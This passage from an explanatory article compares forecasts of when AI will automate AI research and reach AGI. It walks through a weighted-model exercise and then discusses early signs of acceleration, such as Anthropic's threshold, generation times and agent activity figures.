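| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| thezvi, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than a 50% chance in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 for strong forecasters, 2050 for experts |
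| International AI Safety Report, February | AI progress up to 2030 | Slower, steady or much faster |

Differences in definition alone can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. An AI system that could replace all human AI researchers would presumably soon master most other desk work, unless research were unusually easy to automate. So someone who expects AGI in 2050 must expect either that automated research will come much later than 2027 or that it will lead to slow progress in automating other occupations. Weak links and scarce experiments could justify either view. The institute's panel also answered before METR's report, so its members had less evidence that AI was speeding up research.

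### Mixed models and early signs

A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each a weight. The table applies this method to the three possibilities for Anthropic's faster progress. It uses invented numbers to show how to estimate the chance that AI research becomes ten times as fast within a few years.

| | New steady pace | Temporary spurt | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
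| Weight today | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Chance of a tenfold pace | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the pace doubles again next year | 5% | 30% | 70% |

The overall chance of a tenfold pace is about 24 per cent. If the pace doubled again, the weights would shift towards the right-hand column and the chance would rise to 50 per cent; otherwise it would fall to 12 per cent. The exercise lets people who disagree about the future see in advance which observation would change their estimates, and by how much. It doesn't produce the right weights, and it leaves out any process that nobody has thought of.

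*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes an existing threshold for one such observation. Anthropic's policy on dramatic acceleration applies when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On a hyperbola, the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so half the original time remains when growth reaches twice its old pace. In Chan and colleagues' example, that would be about eight months. On the other paths, growth would also reach the threshold, but no explosion would follow.

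Generation time is a more direct sign, because it must keep falling for growth to approach a singularity. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These gaps of a month or two may not be generation times, because training runs can overlap and one model may have done little to build the next. A useful measure would record how long each improvement takes to help produce another.

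Measures of activity are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day in mid-August. This shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but not how much research the agents add. OpenAI's computing power was also growing, which makes the agents' contribution harder to isolate. Tests that hold computing power and human staff fixed would come closer to showing whether the feedback can sustain itself.

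Most of the near-term forecasts are conditional on nobody slowing AI development. This brings back the problem Lucas identified, because people respond to forecasts. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for a pause. If companies paused because they believed the forecast, a superhuman AI researcher might not appear in 2027, and its absence would be little evidence of whether the forecast had been right. Such a forecast would be testable only if the forecasters stated in advance how large a slowdown would make it no longer apply.
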